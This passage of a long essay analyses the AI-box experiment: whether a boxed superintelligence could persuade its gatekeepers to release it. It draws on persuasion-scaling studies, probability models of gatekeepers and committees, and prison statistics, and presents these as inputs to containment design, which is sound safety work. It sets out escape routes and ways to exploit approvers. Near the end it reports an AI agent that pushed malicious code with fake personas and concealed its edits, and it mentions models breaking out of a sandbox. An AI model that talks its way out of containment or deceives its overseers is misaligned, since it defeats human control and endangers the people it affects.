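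Another argument that AI could be far more persuasive than the best humans comes from a blogger who describes how to build such a system. It would start as an imitation of the best human persuaders, which should be possible because such people exist. It would also have vast knowledge and unlimited time to think, and it would never spoil a good position by losing its temper. It would rehearse each reply against simulated listeners, as a chess program tries out moves before making one. The blogger finds it absurd to think that the result would be no better than a human, though he accepts that it's unclear how early in AI's development such a persuader would appear.

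The rehearsal would be only as good as the simulation. A chess program has the exact rules of the game, but a simulated gatekeeper might laugh at a remark that would offend the real one. The AI could correct the simulation after every reply, as long as a wrong guess didn't end the conversation. Knowledge and an even temper may also add less than the recipe suggests. Current AI systems have plenty of both. They beat expert persuaders when running at full speed, but only drew with coached debaters at human speed.

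An AI could also combine the talents of many people. No one persuades everybody, but most people can probably be persuaded by somebody. Suppose five persuaders each succeed with 20% of gatekeepers, and an AI can imitate all five. If they all succeed with the same people, the AI would still succeed with only 20%. If their successes are independent, it could reach 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), and if no two of them persuade the same person, it could reach 100%. In either of the last two cases, the AI would be far more persuasive than any human while using only messages a human could have written.

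These figures assume that the AI picks the right person to imitate, or gets to try them in turn. Switching from stern prophet to old friend mid-conversation may give it away, and some styles depend on who is speaking. A gatekeeper who would have refused all five would still refuse the AI. Still, this is the strongest of the three arguments, because it relies only on abilities that people have already shown.

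### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Sceptics point out that exceptional skill gives a much larger advantage in some activities than in others. Chess and mathematics have clear rules and involve little luck, so a few people can dominate everyone else. Persuasion depends on moods, accidents and listeners who push back, so even a brilliant persuader may do only modestly better than a good one. This randomness limits how often anyone can succeed in a single conversation, but we can't tell from this how high the limit is. One gatekeeper in a quiet room for two hours is also subject to far fewer random influences than an electorate.

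Evolution may already have brought people close to the limit of persuasive ability. Persuading others has presumably helped people to have children for a very long time, whereas few of our ancestors gained much from proving theorems, so we might expect machines to overtake people in mathematics long before they do in persuasion. But evolution also favoured people who were hard to fool, and their defences evolved against other humans. Those defences may not work against a persuader with different strengths, such as one that writes far faster than any human.

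History's great persuaders owed a lot to circumstance too. Rasputin gained his influence over the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and others at court noticed his influence and murdered him. Famous politicians usually rise once or twice, in one political system, and we have few examples of anyone doing so again in a very different one.

Defenders of superpersuasion answer that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years before they carried them out. Such open ambition is much more common among dictators than among the public, which suggests that it helped them gain power. An AI could also wait for a good opportunity, or support several ambitious people at once and drop those who fail. A boxed AI could wait too, but it couldn't choose its gatekeeper, and a laboratory can try not to hire a desperate one.

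Persuasion may also be slow to learn. A program can play millions of games of chess against itself, but it has to try an argument on real people to find out whether it persuades them. Present systems learn mostly from text, which shows them how people behave but gives them little practice at changing that behaviour. This is more likely to slow an AI company down than to stop it, because companies that run chatbots have records of vast numbers of conversations, including some in which users say the chatbot changed their mind. A system that persuades mainly by knowing more than its listener may not need much social practice.

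### What fits through a text channel

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find "10 words that will make me kill myself". He said words don't work that way. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed and turned to a different worry, that AIs could multiply much faster than people and outnumber them.

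Caplan is very probably right, but he chose about the hardest possible request and a very short message. A gatekeeper may read for hours, doesn't have to overcome the fear of death to open a box, and may even believe he is doing good. In the same interview, Caplan admitted that he had underrated AI. GPT-3 got a D on his labour economics exam, and GPT-4 got an A three months later. Such progress wouldn't necessarily weaken his claim, though, because the claim is about the listener, and AI can improve that fast without its readers becoming any easier to persuade.

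A related argument is that a boxed AI is like a superhuman chess program that can use only half its pieces, and so will lose to a mediocre player. Intelligence does need some means to act, but being limited to text isn't such a severe handicap, since some human players won AI-box games using only text. We don't know how many more gatekeepers a better player could persuade under the same limit.

Yudkowsky once proposed a variant of the game that comes closer to testing the limits of the text channel. The gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing that he has destroyed the AI, and he has told his friends that he will do so immediately. The AI player gets one sentence, ready to send as the game begins. Yudkowsky thought he would have a decent chance of winning as the AI, at least against someone who believed they could keep a superhuman AI in a box.

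One reader calculated that the chat software would allow about four tweets' worth of text, and suspected that superintelligence would not help enough in so short a message. Some messages must be too short, since a single character can't persuade anyone. But the same reader expected that if they lost, it would be because they were too curious about what the AI would say next, and a short message can lead a curious gatekeeper to allow a longer conversation. A laboratory that wants to limit how much an AI can type should therefore enforce the limit in software rather than rely on the gatekeeper.

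The channel also limits what the AI can learn about the person it is trying to persuade. Two computers can show identical screens while one runs Windows and the other Linux, and an attack designed for one would usually fail on the other. Similarly, an AI that sees only a gatekeeper's typed replies has trouble telling which arguments would work on him. It would have a much easier time with somebody who has posted his opinions online for twenty years, if its training data included those posts.

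### A ladder of persuasive power

A sceptical blogger ranks the possibilities in five levels, with the fourth split in two. The ranking helps show that people who argue about superpersuasion are often thinking of different levels.

| Rung | What the AI could do | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a fairly good salesman | None, since AI already does this |
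| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best salesman at a local car dealership | It has no money, status or company to offer |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Give people a cause to devote their lives to | Such leaders depended on circumstances and publicity |
| 4a. Charismatic leader at scale | Do the same to many people at once, with a different approach for each | Tailoring to individuals may add little to tailoring for about 100 types |
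| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they never normally would, by means that seem incomprehensible | Hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | Brains may be too hard to predict, and text too narrow to steer them |

The blogger would be surprised if anything above 4a were possible. The argument for the top rung is that some brain state must produce any action a person can perform. Experimenters have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on neurons they had made light-sensitive. Researchers who know an AI model's weights can also construct innocent-looking inputs that make it produce a chosen output. But a seizure is far cruder than walking across a room to pick something up, and a boxed AI can't shine light on its gatekeeper's neurons or read their connections.

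Release from a box requires much less than this. pinkgothic and Ra each got out in the one game they reported, and neither was known as a great persuader, so the second rung can be enough for some gatekeepers in the game. A gatekeeper who fears a real disaster and has firmly resolved to refuse would have to abandon a goal he cares about, so persuading him probably takes the third rung. Only persuading *every* gatekeeper seems to require 4b. Caplan's ten words belong at 4b or higher, so even if he is right about them, he could be wrong to trust a box.

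The ladder mixes how strongly a persuader can influence someone with how many people it can influence. A cult leader who wins the lifelong devotion of one listener in a thousand stands on the third rung, but he would probably fail to persuade a gatekeeper someone else chose. For the box argument, the chance of success with a given gatekeeper matters more than how dramatic the successes are.

### What happens as models grow

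In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasiveness changes as language models get larger. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and recruited 25,982 people, most of whom read one message of roughly 200 words before rating their agreement with a policy. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the researchers assumed that the two largest had at least 300 billion.

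*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that a model of average size moved its readers by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The fitted curve is logarithmic and implies that each tenfold increase in size adds about 2.9 points. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters therefore helps only as much as going from 1 billion to 10 billion, although it takes ten times as many extra parameters. The two largest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat a set of messages written by humans.

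The researchers also examined why larger models were more persuasive. They scored each message from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on topic and arguing for the right side. After they adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a statistically significant effect on persuasiveness. The largest models already scored a perfect 3, so making models larger could not raise the score further. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore expected persuasiveness to reach an "imminent ceiling" of about 12 points for messages of this kind, though perhaps a higher one for models trained to persuade. They cautioned that this explanation was tentative because they had not assigned the scores at random.

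*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, suggested that once a model reaches a certain size, better training data or specialised training may matter more than making it larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested several such methods in live conversations, averaging nine minutes, between 19 models and 76,977 British adults. The conversations were 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model in one comparison and 52% more persuasive in another, so the ceiling that the earlier study found for single messages does not apply to a chat.

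| Change | Estimated gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, openly available models | 2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
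| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o after its initial training raised its persuasiveness by more than the fitted curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

Three rows of the table are crude tests of the recipe for a superhuman persuader. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would persuade the listener most, which is a simple form of rehearsal. Its training data covered 56,283 conversations, more than five times as many as a typical canvasser in the expert experiments had held in a whole career. Choosing replies this way helped modestly. Telling the AI about the listener's opinions, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, helped even less, which is evidence against the idea that a persuader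 gains enormously from knowing its target. However, the rehearsal looked only one reply ahead, and the AI was told far less about each listener than someone who knew them well would know.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the best combination of these methods would move listeners 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. In the later experiments against expert humans, newer models averaged 13.9 points. The two projects differed too much for a precise comparison, but the newer figure shows no sign of a sudden leap in persuasiveness.

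### Why the curves leave the limit open

A logarithmic curve keeps rising, though ever more slowly, so diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling. Taken literally, the curve for conversations implies that getting a persuader from 15.9 points to 50 would take more than 21 tenfold increases in computing power. Nobody will do that, but the calculation assumes that only more computing power makes persuaders better, and the two versions of GPT-4o show that other changes can too.

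For the same reason, we can't easily use the curves to predict how persuasive a superintelligence would be. They relate persuasion to a model's size or the computing power spent on it, while a superintelligence is defined by its much greater ability. If researchers found a way to get far more ability from the same computing power, the curve could stay the same and still not predict how persuasive the new system would be.

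Persuasiveness also jumps in the data from single messages. Models that scored 2 or less for legibility, relevance and arguing the right side had no measurable persuasive effect, but persuasiveness rose steeply as scores approached 3. Tests of only the weakest models would have given no sign of this rise. Another ability that present models lack, such as working out what a particular gatekeeper most wants to hear, might produce a second jump, but existing measurements can't show whether it would.

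The agreement scale stops at 100, so if listeners start at 50 on average, no persuader can move them by more than 50 points on average. Any curve drawn on this scale must eventually flatten, even if the persuader's power over a gatekeeper's decision keeps growing.

Some of the obstacles that researchers expect AI persuasion to face outside the laboratory are also weaker for a boxed AI. Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI persuasion may be limited by a shortage of attention, because few people will choose to sit through long political arguments with a chatbot. A gatekeeper whose job is to talk with the AI can't avoid the conversation. The experiments with expert persuaders were between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note in that study that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. A boxed AI might have months to build a relationship with its gatekeeper.

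But none of this shows that there is room to improve on the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication which hold that there are hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded, and a better persuader would not remove those limits. The most persuasive combinations of methods also produced more errors, which matters if the gatekeeper checks facts. About 30% of the AI's factual claims were inaccurate in those combinations, compared with 16% on average. Telling one model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

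A more informative curve would relate a model's general ability to its success with people who have resolved to refuse. The organisers of the proposed trial of a language model as the boxed AI could start to plot this curve by testing a series of models, from weak to strong. A release rate that levelled off while the models kept improving at everything else would be the first direct evidence of a ceiling on persuasion. If the rate kept climbing, nostalgebraist's doubt would be much harder to defend.

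## How the game differs from real containment

Even a carefully measured release rate from the AI-box game would show only how often one volunteer lets the AI out during an evening at a keyboard. People guarding a real superintelligence would work under different conditions, some of which would make release less likely and others more likely. The table assumes a laboratory that takes the danger seriously.

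| Difference | In the game | In a real laboratory | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gatekeeper can lose | Pride and usually a small bet | His job, his freedom, perhaps his life | Gatekeeper |
| Choice of gatekeeper | Mostly curious volunteers | Staff whom the laboratory selects and trains | Gatekeeper |
| Ending the conversation | Only after the agreed time | Whenever he likes | Gatekeeper |
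| Advice | None from real people | Colleagues, and a night's sleep | Gatekeeper |
| Checking the AI's claims | The AI player supplies the results | Staff can run their own tests | Gatekeeper |
| Authority to release | One person | Several people, if the laboratory wishes | Gatekeeper |
| Length | A few hours | Months or years | AI |
| People exposed | One | Every shift, and every replacement | AI |
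| What the AI can offer | Imaginary cures and riches | Work of real value | AI |
| Outside pressure | None | Customers, competitors, governments | AI |
| Other ways out | They don't count | They count | AI |

Counting the rows would be pointless, since one large difference could outweigh all the others. Research on hypothetical choices leaves open whether real losses or real temptations would have the larger effect. Some of the other rows are easier to reason about.

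Gatekeepers in the game lack the time alone and second opinion that people normally rely on when pressed for a decision. One reader of *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* would agree that many of a real AI's proposals sounded plausible, then sleep on them and ask other smart people. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the gatekeeper can pause like this only within the story.

If the rules had required a few days of silence between the decision to open the box and the release, at least one game might have ended differently. Readers asked SoundLogic, the gatekeeper in Tuxedage's first win as the AI, whether the decision still seemed right. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic no longer stood by it, and described it as a phase that had lasted quite a while rather than a momentary lapse. More time to talk, however, would help the AI. Tuxedage tells AI players that the time limit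 works against them because they are racing to get through everything they have prepared. A laboratory should therefore keep conversations with an AI short and give gatekeepers a long time to think before any release.

Real staff could also test the AI's honesty. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper about confined AIs that only answer questions, proposes asking questions that people could eventually answer for themselves, and checking a random sample after the AI has replied. An AI that lied in 1% of its answers would pass a thousand such checks about once in 23,000 tries. The test is good at catching frequent lies, but it would probably miss a single lie in a million answers, and it doesn't help with answers that nobody can check.

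### What Yudkowsky excluded, and why

Yudkowsky left out several of these features on purpose. He was testing two claims, and he explains each player's rules by saying which claim they were meant to test.

Yudkowsky based the rules for the AI player on what he calls a "very strong claim", that a transhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He therefore excluded real bribes and threats, tricks, and dangerous gifts. An AI could use these to escape without changing anybody's mind about releasing it.

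The rules for the gatekeeper are meant to test the opposing claim, made by someone who cannot imagine being persuaded once he has made up his mind. A gatekeeper who left after five minutes or handed the decision to a committee would keep the AI in without testing that claim. The gatekeeper can still invent friends and make the AI refute their "advice".

Yudkowsky also ruled out escape through people who have no right to decide whether to release the AI, unless both players agreed to include it. He notes that a real AI could get out by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone if security were lax enough.

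These design choices made sense for the dispute of 2002, but they removed most of what a security engineer would want to know about a particular box, including things that would help the AI and things that would stop it. Anyone who cites the games as evidence against boxing in general is applying them to arrangements that the games' designer deliberately left out.

### Release without persuasion

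People may free a boxed AI without it asking them to. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists several reasons why people might release an AI or build one that was never confined. A company could make more money by letting the AI run things, and would fear losing to competitors that did. Researchers might believe that their system was too weak to be dangerous, or that they had made it safe. Some people might decide that confining it was wrong. Someone who was dying or losing a war might take the risk, which would even be rational if they cared mostly about their own survival. A later summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), adds criminal and terrorist motives.

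The commercial motive is the easiest to believe. Sotala points out that the trading industry trusts programs with enormous sums despite the danger of large losses, such as the $440 million that Knight Capital lost through a software glitch in 2012. In the discussion *AI Box Experiment are people still interested*, one commenter accepts that a real box could use safeguards that the game lacks, but argues that whoever boxes less will probably have the more effective AI, so someone will loosen the restrictions far enough for an escape. This could happen even if the gatekeeper never gave in to the AI, because his employer would change his instructions.

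Sotala also describes an AI that gains control without leaving its box. After it has been right for long enough, staff may follow its recommendations automatically, partly because nobody gets blamed for doing what the system advised. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* adds that a society could come to depend on such an AI so heavily that people would not dare to turn it off. A two-hour game can't test for this because the gatekeeper never has to depend on the AI for anything.

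Some escape routes need no human decision. For instance, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox during internal tests in 2026, a case Schneier (2026) discusses in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*.

These other routes raise the chance that a box fails, but they don't raise the chance that a gatekeeper gives in to argument. Someone deciding whether to rely on a box needs to know the total chance that it fails, but software flaws and greedy employers aren't evidence that a superintelligence could talk its way out.

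### Months instead of hours

Suppose a gatekeeper has a 1% chance of opening the box each day, independent of earlier days. The chance that he holds out for *n* days is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of a release by then is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That chance passes one half on day 69 and reaches 97% after a year. A daily chance of 0.1% still gives a 31% chance of release over a year. Keeping the yearly chance below 1% would require a daily chance under about one in 36,000.

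Now suppose that one gatekeeper in a hundred gives in on the first day and the other 99 would never open the box. The chance of a release on the first day is again 1%, but it is still 1% after a year, because anyone who gets through the first day is one of the 99. Under this model, the risk grows with the number of gatekeepers hired. A laboratory that employs ten gatekeepers, one after another, has about a 10% chance of hiring at least one who gives in. With a hundred, the chance is about 63%.

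The two models have different implications for staffing. If every gatekeeper has the same constant daily chance of being persuaded, replacing people makes no difference. If people are either persuadable or not, the laboratory should find someone who has held out and keep that person as long as possible. A third possibility is that gatekeepers weaken as they get to know the AI, in which case frequent replacement would help.

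A two-hour game can't distinguish these models, since all of them can produce the same release rate on the first day. Researchers could tell them apart by following gatekeepers who keep serving after they have refused. With a constant 1% daily chance, about 260 of 1,000 gatekeepers would release the AI over 30 days, spread across the month. With fixed types, about 10 would, all on the first day. A release rate that rose from week to week among those still holding out would suggest that familiarity wears people down.

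Even one gatekeeper who refuses for a full year favours the fixed types over the constant 1% rate by about 39 to 1, because the chance of this is 99% under the fixed types and 2.6% under the constant rate. The same year is only weak evidence against a constant rate of 0.1%, under which 69% of gatekeepers would last that long. It is no evidence at all if the AI never tried to persuade the gatekeeper. An AI that planned to ask only once, after a year of useful work, would produce the same record until it asked.

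Real gatekeepers probably fit neither model neatly. If one in ten had a 10% chance of giving in each day and the rest were immovable, the first-day chance would again be 1%, but the total would level off at 10%. Evidence from current experiments is limited, but people in the quiz study grew warier of Claude once they had confidently rejected its false advice. That is some reason to doubt that each day would be as dangerous as the last, at least for an AI that gets caught lying.

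The calculation also affects how to interpret the lower bound from the games. If Yudkowsky had only a 15% chance of release in each session, however many times he had already faced the same gatekeeper, he would have a 56% chance over five sessions. But if 15% is the share of people who can be persuaded at all, the fifth session would not raise his chance.

### Shared authority

The natural fix for a weak gatekeeper is to require several approvals. If three approvers each give in 10% of the time, independently of one another, all three give in only 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

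Independence is a strong assumption for three people who work in the same laboratory and hear from the same AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI finds an argument that moves all three, and that each approver still gives in 10% of the time overall. In the remaining cases, each gives in independently with probability *x*, where 0.05 + 0.95*x* = 0.10, so *x* is about 5.3%. The chance that all three approve is then 0.05 + 0.95*x*³, or about 5%, which is fifty times the figure for independent approvers. Adding more approvers could not bring it below 5% if the shared argument moved them too.

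| Who must agree to a release | Approvers independent | 5% chance of an argument that moves all three |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The bottom row shows the risk when a laboratory adds people who can each open the box alone. With three such people, the AI has three chances instead of one.

Yudkowsky suggested testing several such arrangements but said he lacked the time to run them. In one, the AI must persuade all or a majority of a committee of real players. In another, a single player acts out a whole committee. In the most interesting, each committee member can physically free the AI, but the rules allow it only if the members act together. The AI may talk secretly with any member, who may then report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. If the members decide independently, the risk of release is 0.1% if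 they all follow the rules and 27% if any one of them is willing to free the AI alone. A trial would show how much trust and reporting can narrow that gap.

One forum reader proposed adding a second gatekeeper, unknown to the AI and the first gatekeeper, who sees only the transcript. A conversation that exploited the first gatekeeper's private worries might not move the second, although a generally convincing argument could still work on both. In *The AI Box Box*, another forum proposal, the person who talks to the AI cannot release it and only makes a brief statement afterwards to a committee that decides. Less of the AI's text reaches the committee, so the AI has less to persuade them with, but they also learn less about whether they should release it.

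How much any of this helps depends on whether approvers fail independently or together, which is the underlying disagreement in one exchange about committees. A commenter called the single gatekeeper incompetent security, and said that convincing a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder than convincing one. Another replied that a committee would be like making a five-inch fence half an inch higher, because a superintelligence would see each member as another copy of the same kind of brain. In the table's terms, the first commenter expects results near the 0.1% for independent approvers, while the second expects the approvers to give in together nearly every time. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* is closer to the second view, since it expects a superintelligence to exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses better than any human could.

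Neither side had data. A trial could collect some for human persuaders by recording how often approvers in the same group give in together. Suppose each approver gave in 10% of the time and the trial used 200 groups of three. If the approvers were independent, a unanimous release would happen about once in every five such trials. If a shared weakness made all three give in together 5% of the time, it would happen about ten times in each trial. That difference is large enough to detect with human persuaders, though a superintelligence's arguments might well work on more people at once than a human's would.

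### Whether a small chance caps the whole system

Some people think that none of these refinements matters much. One commenter on Yudkowsky's games argued that even a 1% chance of the AI talking its way out is catastrophic for security. In the commenter's view, the builders can never be more than 99% safe, no matter how many other techniques they add, because the AI has a 1% chance of persuading somebody to switch those techniques off.

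Another commenter replied that designers can lower the total risk by making escape attempts less frequent. A prisoner with a 1% chance of escaping might not try if failure meant death. Designers might likewise build an AI that doesn't try to escape when its odds are that poor.

The first commenter answered that making the attempt rarer changes the problem, and the lower risk then becomes the new cap. The commenter also argued that desperate people do try, having just read about someone who escaped from a North Korean prison camp with odds that looked no better than one in a hundred. An AI needn't enjoy risk to do the same if a 1% chance is its best option. The reply was that its keepers should therefore try to make staying contained a fairly good option.

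Part of this quarrel is about what the 1% measures. If it is the chance that persuasion defeats the box over its whole life, with every precaution already included, then it is a cap by definition. If it is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk from persuasion is that 1% multiplied by the chance that the AI makes an attempt. A 10% chance of an attempt gives a risk of 0.1%. The first commenter can call 0.1% the new cap, but the builder has still cut the risk tenfold.

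The image of a chain also fits some systems better than others. It fits a box with several exits, any one of which is enough for the AI to escape. If software flaws let the AI out 5% of the time and persuasion independently does so 1% of the time, the total is about 6%, and a perfect gatekeeper would only reduce it to 5%. The image fits badly when the AI must get past every barrier. If the AI persuades the gatekeeper but still faces a separate lock that fails one time in ten, the 1% becomes 0.1%. The original argument assumes that the gatekeeper can be persuaded to disable the lock as well. That is true in the game, where he alone controls the release, but in a laboratory it depends on who can disable the lock, which the builders decide in advance.

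Deterrence is a less reliable defence. If the AI values escape at 1, a failed attempt at 0 and staying quietly in the box at *v*, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than *v*. With a 1% chance of success, the AI should stay put unless staying is worth less than a hundredth as much as escaping. An AI with modest aims might easily value the box enough to stay, but one that wanted the resources of the whole planet might not, and its keepers could do little to make the box attractive enough.

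Deterrence also requires that the AI lose something when it fails. If it can make a request every day and merely hear "no", a constant 1% daily chance brings the yearly risk back to 97%. Suppose instead that the laboratory shuts the AI down for good whenever it recognises a failed attempt. If it recognises a fraction *d* of them, the chance that the AI ever gets out is *p*/(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)). With *p* at 1%, recognising one failed attempt in ten holds the total to about 9%, and recognising half holds it to about 2%, however long the AI stays in the box. But the laboratory would lose a useful system, and might shut down a harmless one by mistake. The rule also relies on people to tell manipulation from honest advice, and a very skilled persuader's failed attempts would presumably be harder to recognise.

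## Evidence from prisons and from AI agents

Prisons are the obvious counter-example to the AI-box argument, and the sceptical blogger who ranked levels of persuasive power relies on them. Prisoners have human-level intelligence, most would like to leave, and they talk with their guards every day, yet very few talk their way out. The blogger adds that gatekeepers in the AI-box games knew they were chatting with Yudkowsky and guarding nothing, whereas real prisons mostly succeed despite imperfect security. The blogger concludes that people who really try can keep a human-level intelligence in a box without much trouble, but admits to being glib about the reply that an AI has to succeed only once.

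Official figures for England and Wales support the factual part of this argument. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) gives a prison population of 87,342 on 31 March 2026. The ministry's *HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) records 14 escapes in the year to that date. All 14 were from escorts, who take prisoners to places such as courts and hospitals. Nobody escaped from inside a prison, and there have been no more than four such escapes in any year since the year to March 2005. Category A prisoners, whom the ministry considers highly dangerous if they escape, have escaped twice in 29 years.

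| How prisoners got out | Number | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from inside a closed prison | 0 | Walls, locks and staff |
| Escape from an escort | 14 | Escorting staff |
| Absconding from open conditions | 78 | No physical barrier |
| Failure to return from temporary release | 51 | Nothing, since they were already outside |
| Release in error | 192 | Staff, who made a mistake |

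The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) counts a release as an escape if the prisoner deliberately brought it about, for example by impersonating someone else. If nobody noticed the trick, the release would be recorded as an error instead. Even if prisoners had secretly arranged all 192 releases recorded as errors, that would be only about one for every 455 people in prison.

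### Why so few prisoners talk their way out

These rates are far below 15%, the low end of the range for Yudkowsky's games, but they are per prisoner rather than per attempt, and nobody knows how many prisoners seriously tried to talk their way out. If every prisoner had tried once during the year and failed, the upper end of the 95% interval for their chance of success would be about one in 24,000. If only one in a thousand had tried, it would be about 4%. With only nine attempts in the whole country, it would be about 34%, and the prison record would be consistent with Yudkowsky's.

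Serious attempts may well be rare. Prisoners on temporary licence were already outside and didn't have to persuade anyone, yet in 404,005 releases during the year they failed to return only 51 times, or about once in 7,900. Prisons mostly grant these releases to people near the end of their sentences, who have the least to gain by running. Still, the figure suggests that a release date and the fear of a longer sentence prevent many of the escapes that the prison argument credits guards with preventing, and a boxed AI might have neither reason to stay.

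A guard also has no authority to release anyone, so a prisoner who completely won him over would still face other locked doors and other staff. Parole board members most resemble gatekeepers, because they decide whether a prisoner is safe to release. A prisoner who deceives them leaves lawfully, so the escape figures don't include him. The prison record is therefore better evidence for dividing the power to release prisoners among several people than for anyone's ability to resist persuasion.

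Prisons are also better at holding people than at blocking communication. Staff in England and Wales recorded 11,916 finds of mobile phones in the same year. A prisoner with a phone is still in his cell, but a boxed AI with a network connection has most of what it needs to escape. Escaped prisoners are usually easy to recapture, and only 4 of the 14 were still at large after 30 days. A superintelligence that could copy itself to other computers might be impossible to recapture.

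Among 87,000 prisoners there must be some accomplished swindlers, so the record is evidence about fairly persuasive humans. It doesn't show that a more persuasive captive would also fail, just as, in d'Almeida's analysis, a man's acceptance of beer doesn't show whether he would accept whisky. Prisons also design their procedures around tricks that people have tried before, and a superintelligence could think of new ones.

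### The Clinton escape

One escape shows that prisoners can win over staff who have a great deal to lose. In June 2015, two convicted murderers, Richard Matt and David Sweat, broke out of the Clinton Correctional Facility, a maximum-security prison in northern New York. According to the television station WTSP (2016), the state's Inspector General reported a year later that the two men had coaxed a female employee and a male guard into giving them tools. The Inspector General called the employee's conduct "willful" and "criminal", and the guard's actions "reckless".

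The employee, Joyce Mitchell, was a supervisor in the tailor shop where both men worked. Courthouse News' *Watchdog Slams Officials for NY Prison Escape* reports that she smuggled hacksaw blades to them in frozen hamburger meat. Mitchell said she fell for a fantasy of helping them escape, according to Prison Legal News' *New York Prison Scrutinized, Employees Charged Following High Profile Escape*. She pleaded guilty and received a sentence of two years and four months to seven years.

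Mitchell helped even though she risked her job and her freedom. The games could not show that someone would do this with real stakes. But we can't use this case to estimate how often such persuasion works, because we know about Mitchell because the escape succeeded, and we don't know how many prisoners had tried the same thing on other employees and failed.

The escape would not have counted as a win under Yudkowsky's rules. Mitchell had no authority to release anyone, so she was closer to a night janitor, whom those rules exclude, than to a gatekeeper. She gave the prisoners tools, but they still had to cut their way out unnoticed. According to the Lake Oconee Breeze's *On one-year anniversary of dramatic prison break* (2016), Sweat spent 85 nights outside his cell working on the escape. AP lists failures to search employees' bags, careless night counts and poor supervision of inmates and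 civilian staff. A thorough bag search might have made Mitchell's cooperation useless to the prisoners.

Publicity doesn't seem to have removed the weakness. The public broadcaster BTPM (2018) describes a later Inspector General's report that began with an improper relationship between an inmate and a civilian worker at Clinton in 2017. McFadzean had a similar warning before he opened the box, although losing a game is much less serious than losing a prisoner.

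### An AI agent and a maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI system put pressure on a real person who had the power to refuse it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the incident, which happened during a test of AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The institute gave the agents a security exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately allowed them onto the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

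In 10 of 122 runs with seven models, the institute found that an agent had acted outside the exercise. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose to change. The agent created false identities and used them to press for the code's acceptance. When somebody challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused the code.

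The challenge came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his job prospects. In Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, he says the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's Claude and stood by them. He had also run the code in an isolated environment, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

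This maintainer is closer to an AI-box gatekeeper than any prison guard is. The agent sought the maintainer's approval and could do so only by sending messages, and the maintainer had the authority to refuse. But the maintainer was guarding a piece of software, and the agent was already online. AISI says the agent did not break out of its test environment.

The maintainer also had help that gatekeepers in the game don't have. Demir, a stranger, warned the maintainer about the code, and anyone who doubted the agent's claims could test them. But Demir found the code by chance, and we don't know what the maintainer would have decided without him. AISI acknowledges that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

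The agent had its own advantage, because Demir believed he was arguing with a human and the agent could invent a second user who agreed with the first. Even with a very simple box, the gatekeeper knows that every message from the box comes from the AI. The AI therefore can't easily fake independent supporters, as long as the gatekeeper doesn't get other messages that it could have written.

The case is weak evidence about how often persuasion succeeds, because it consists of one refusal by one gatekeeper. With no successes in one attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 97.5%. A refusal is only 1.65 times as likely if the success rate is 1% as it is if the rate is 40%. The 122 runs should not be used as the number of attempts, because most of them involved no attempt to persuade anybody. The 19 actions are not independent attempts either, since they came mainly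 from one agent's sustained effort.

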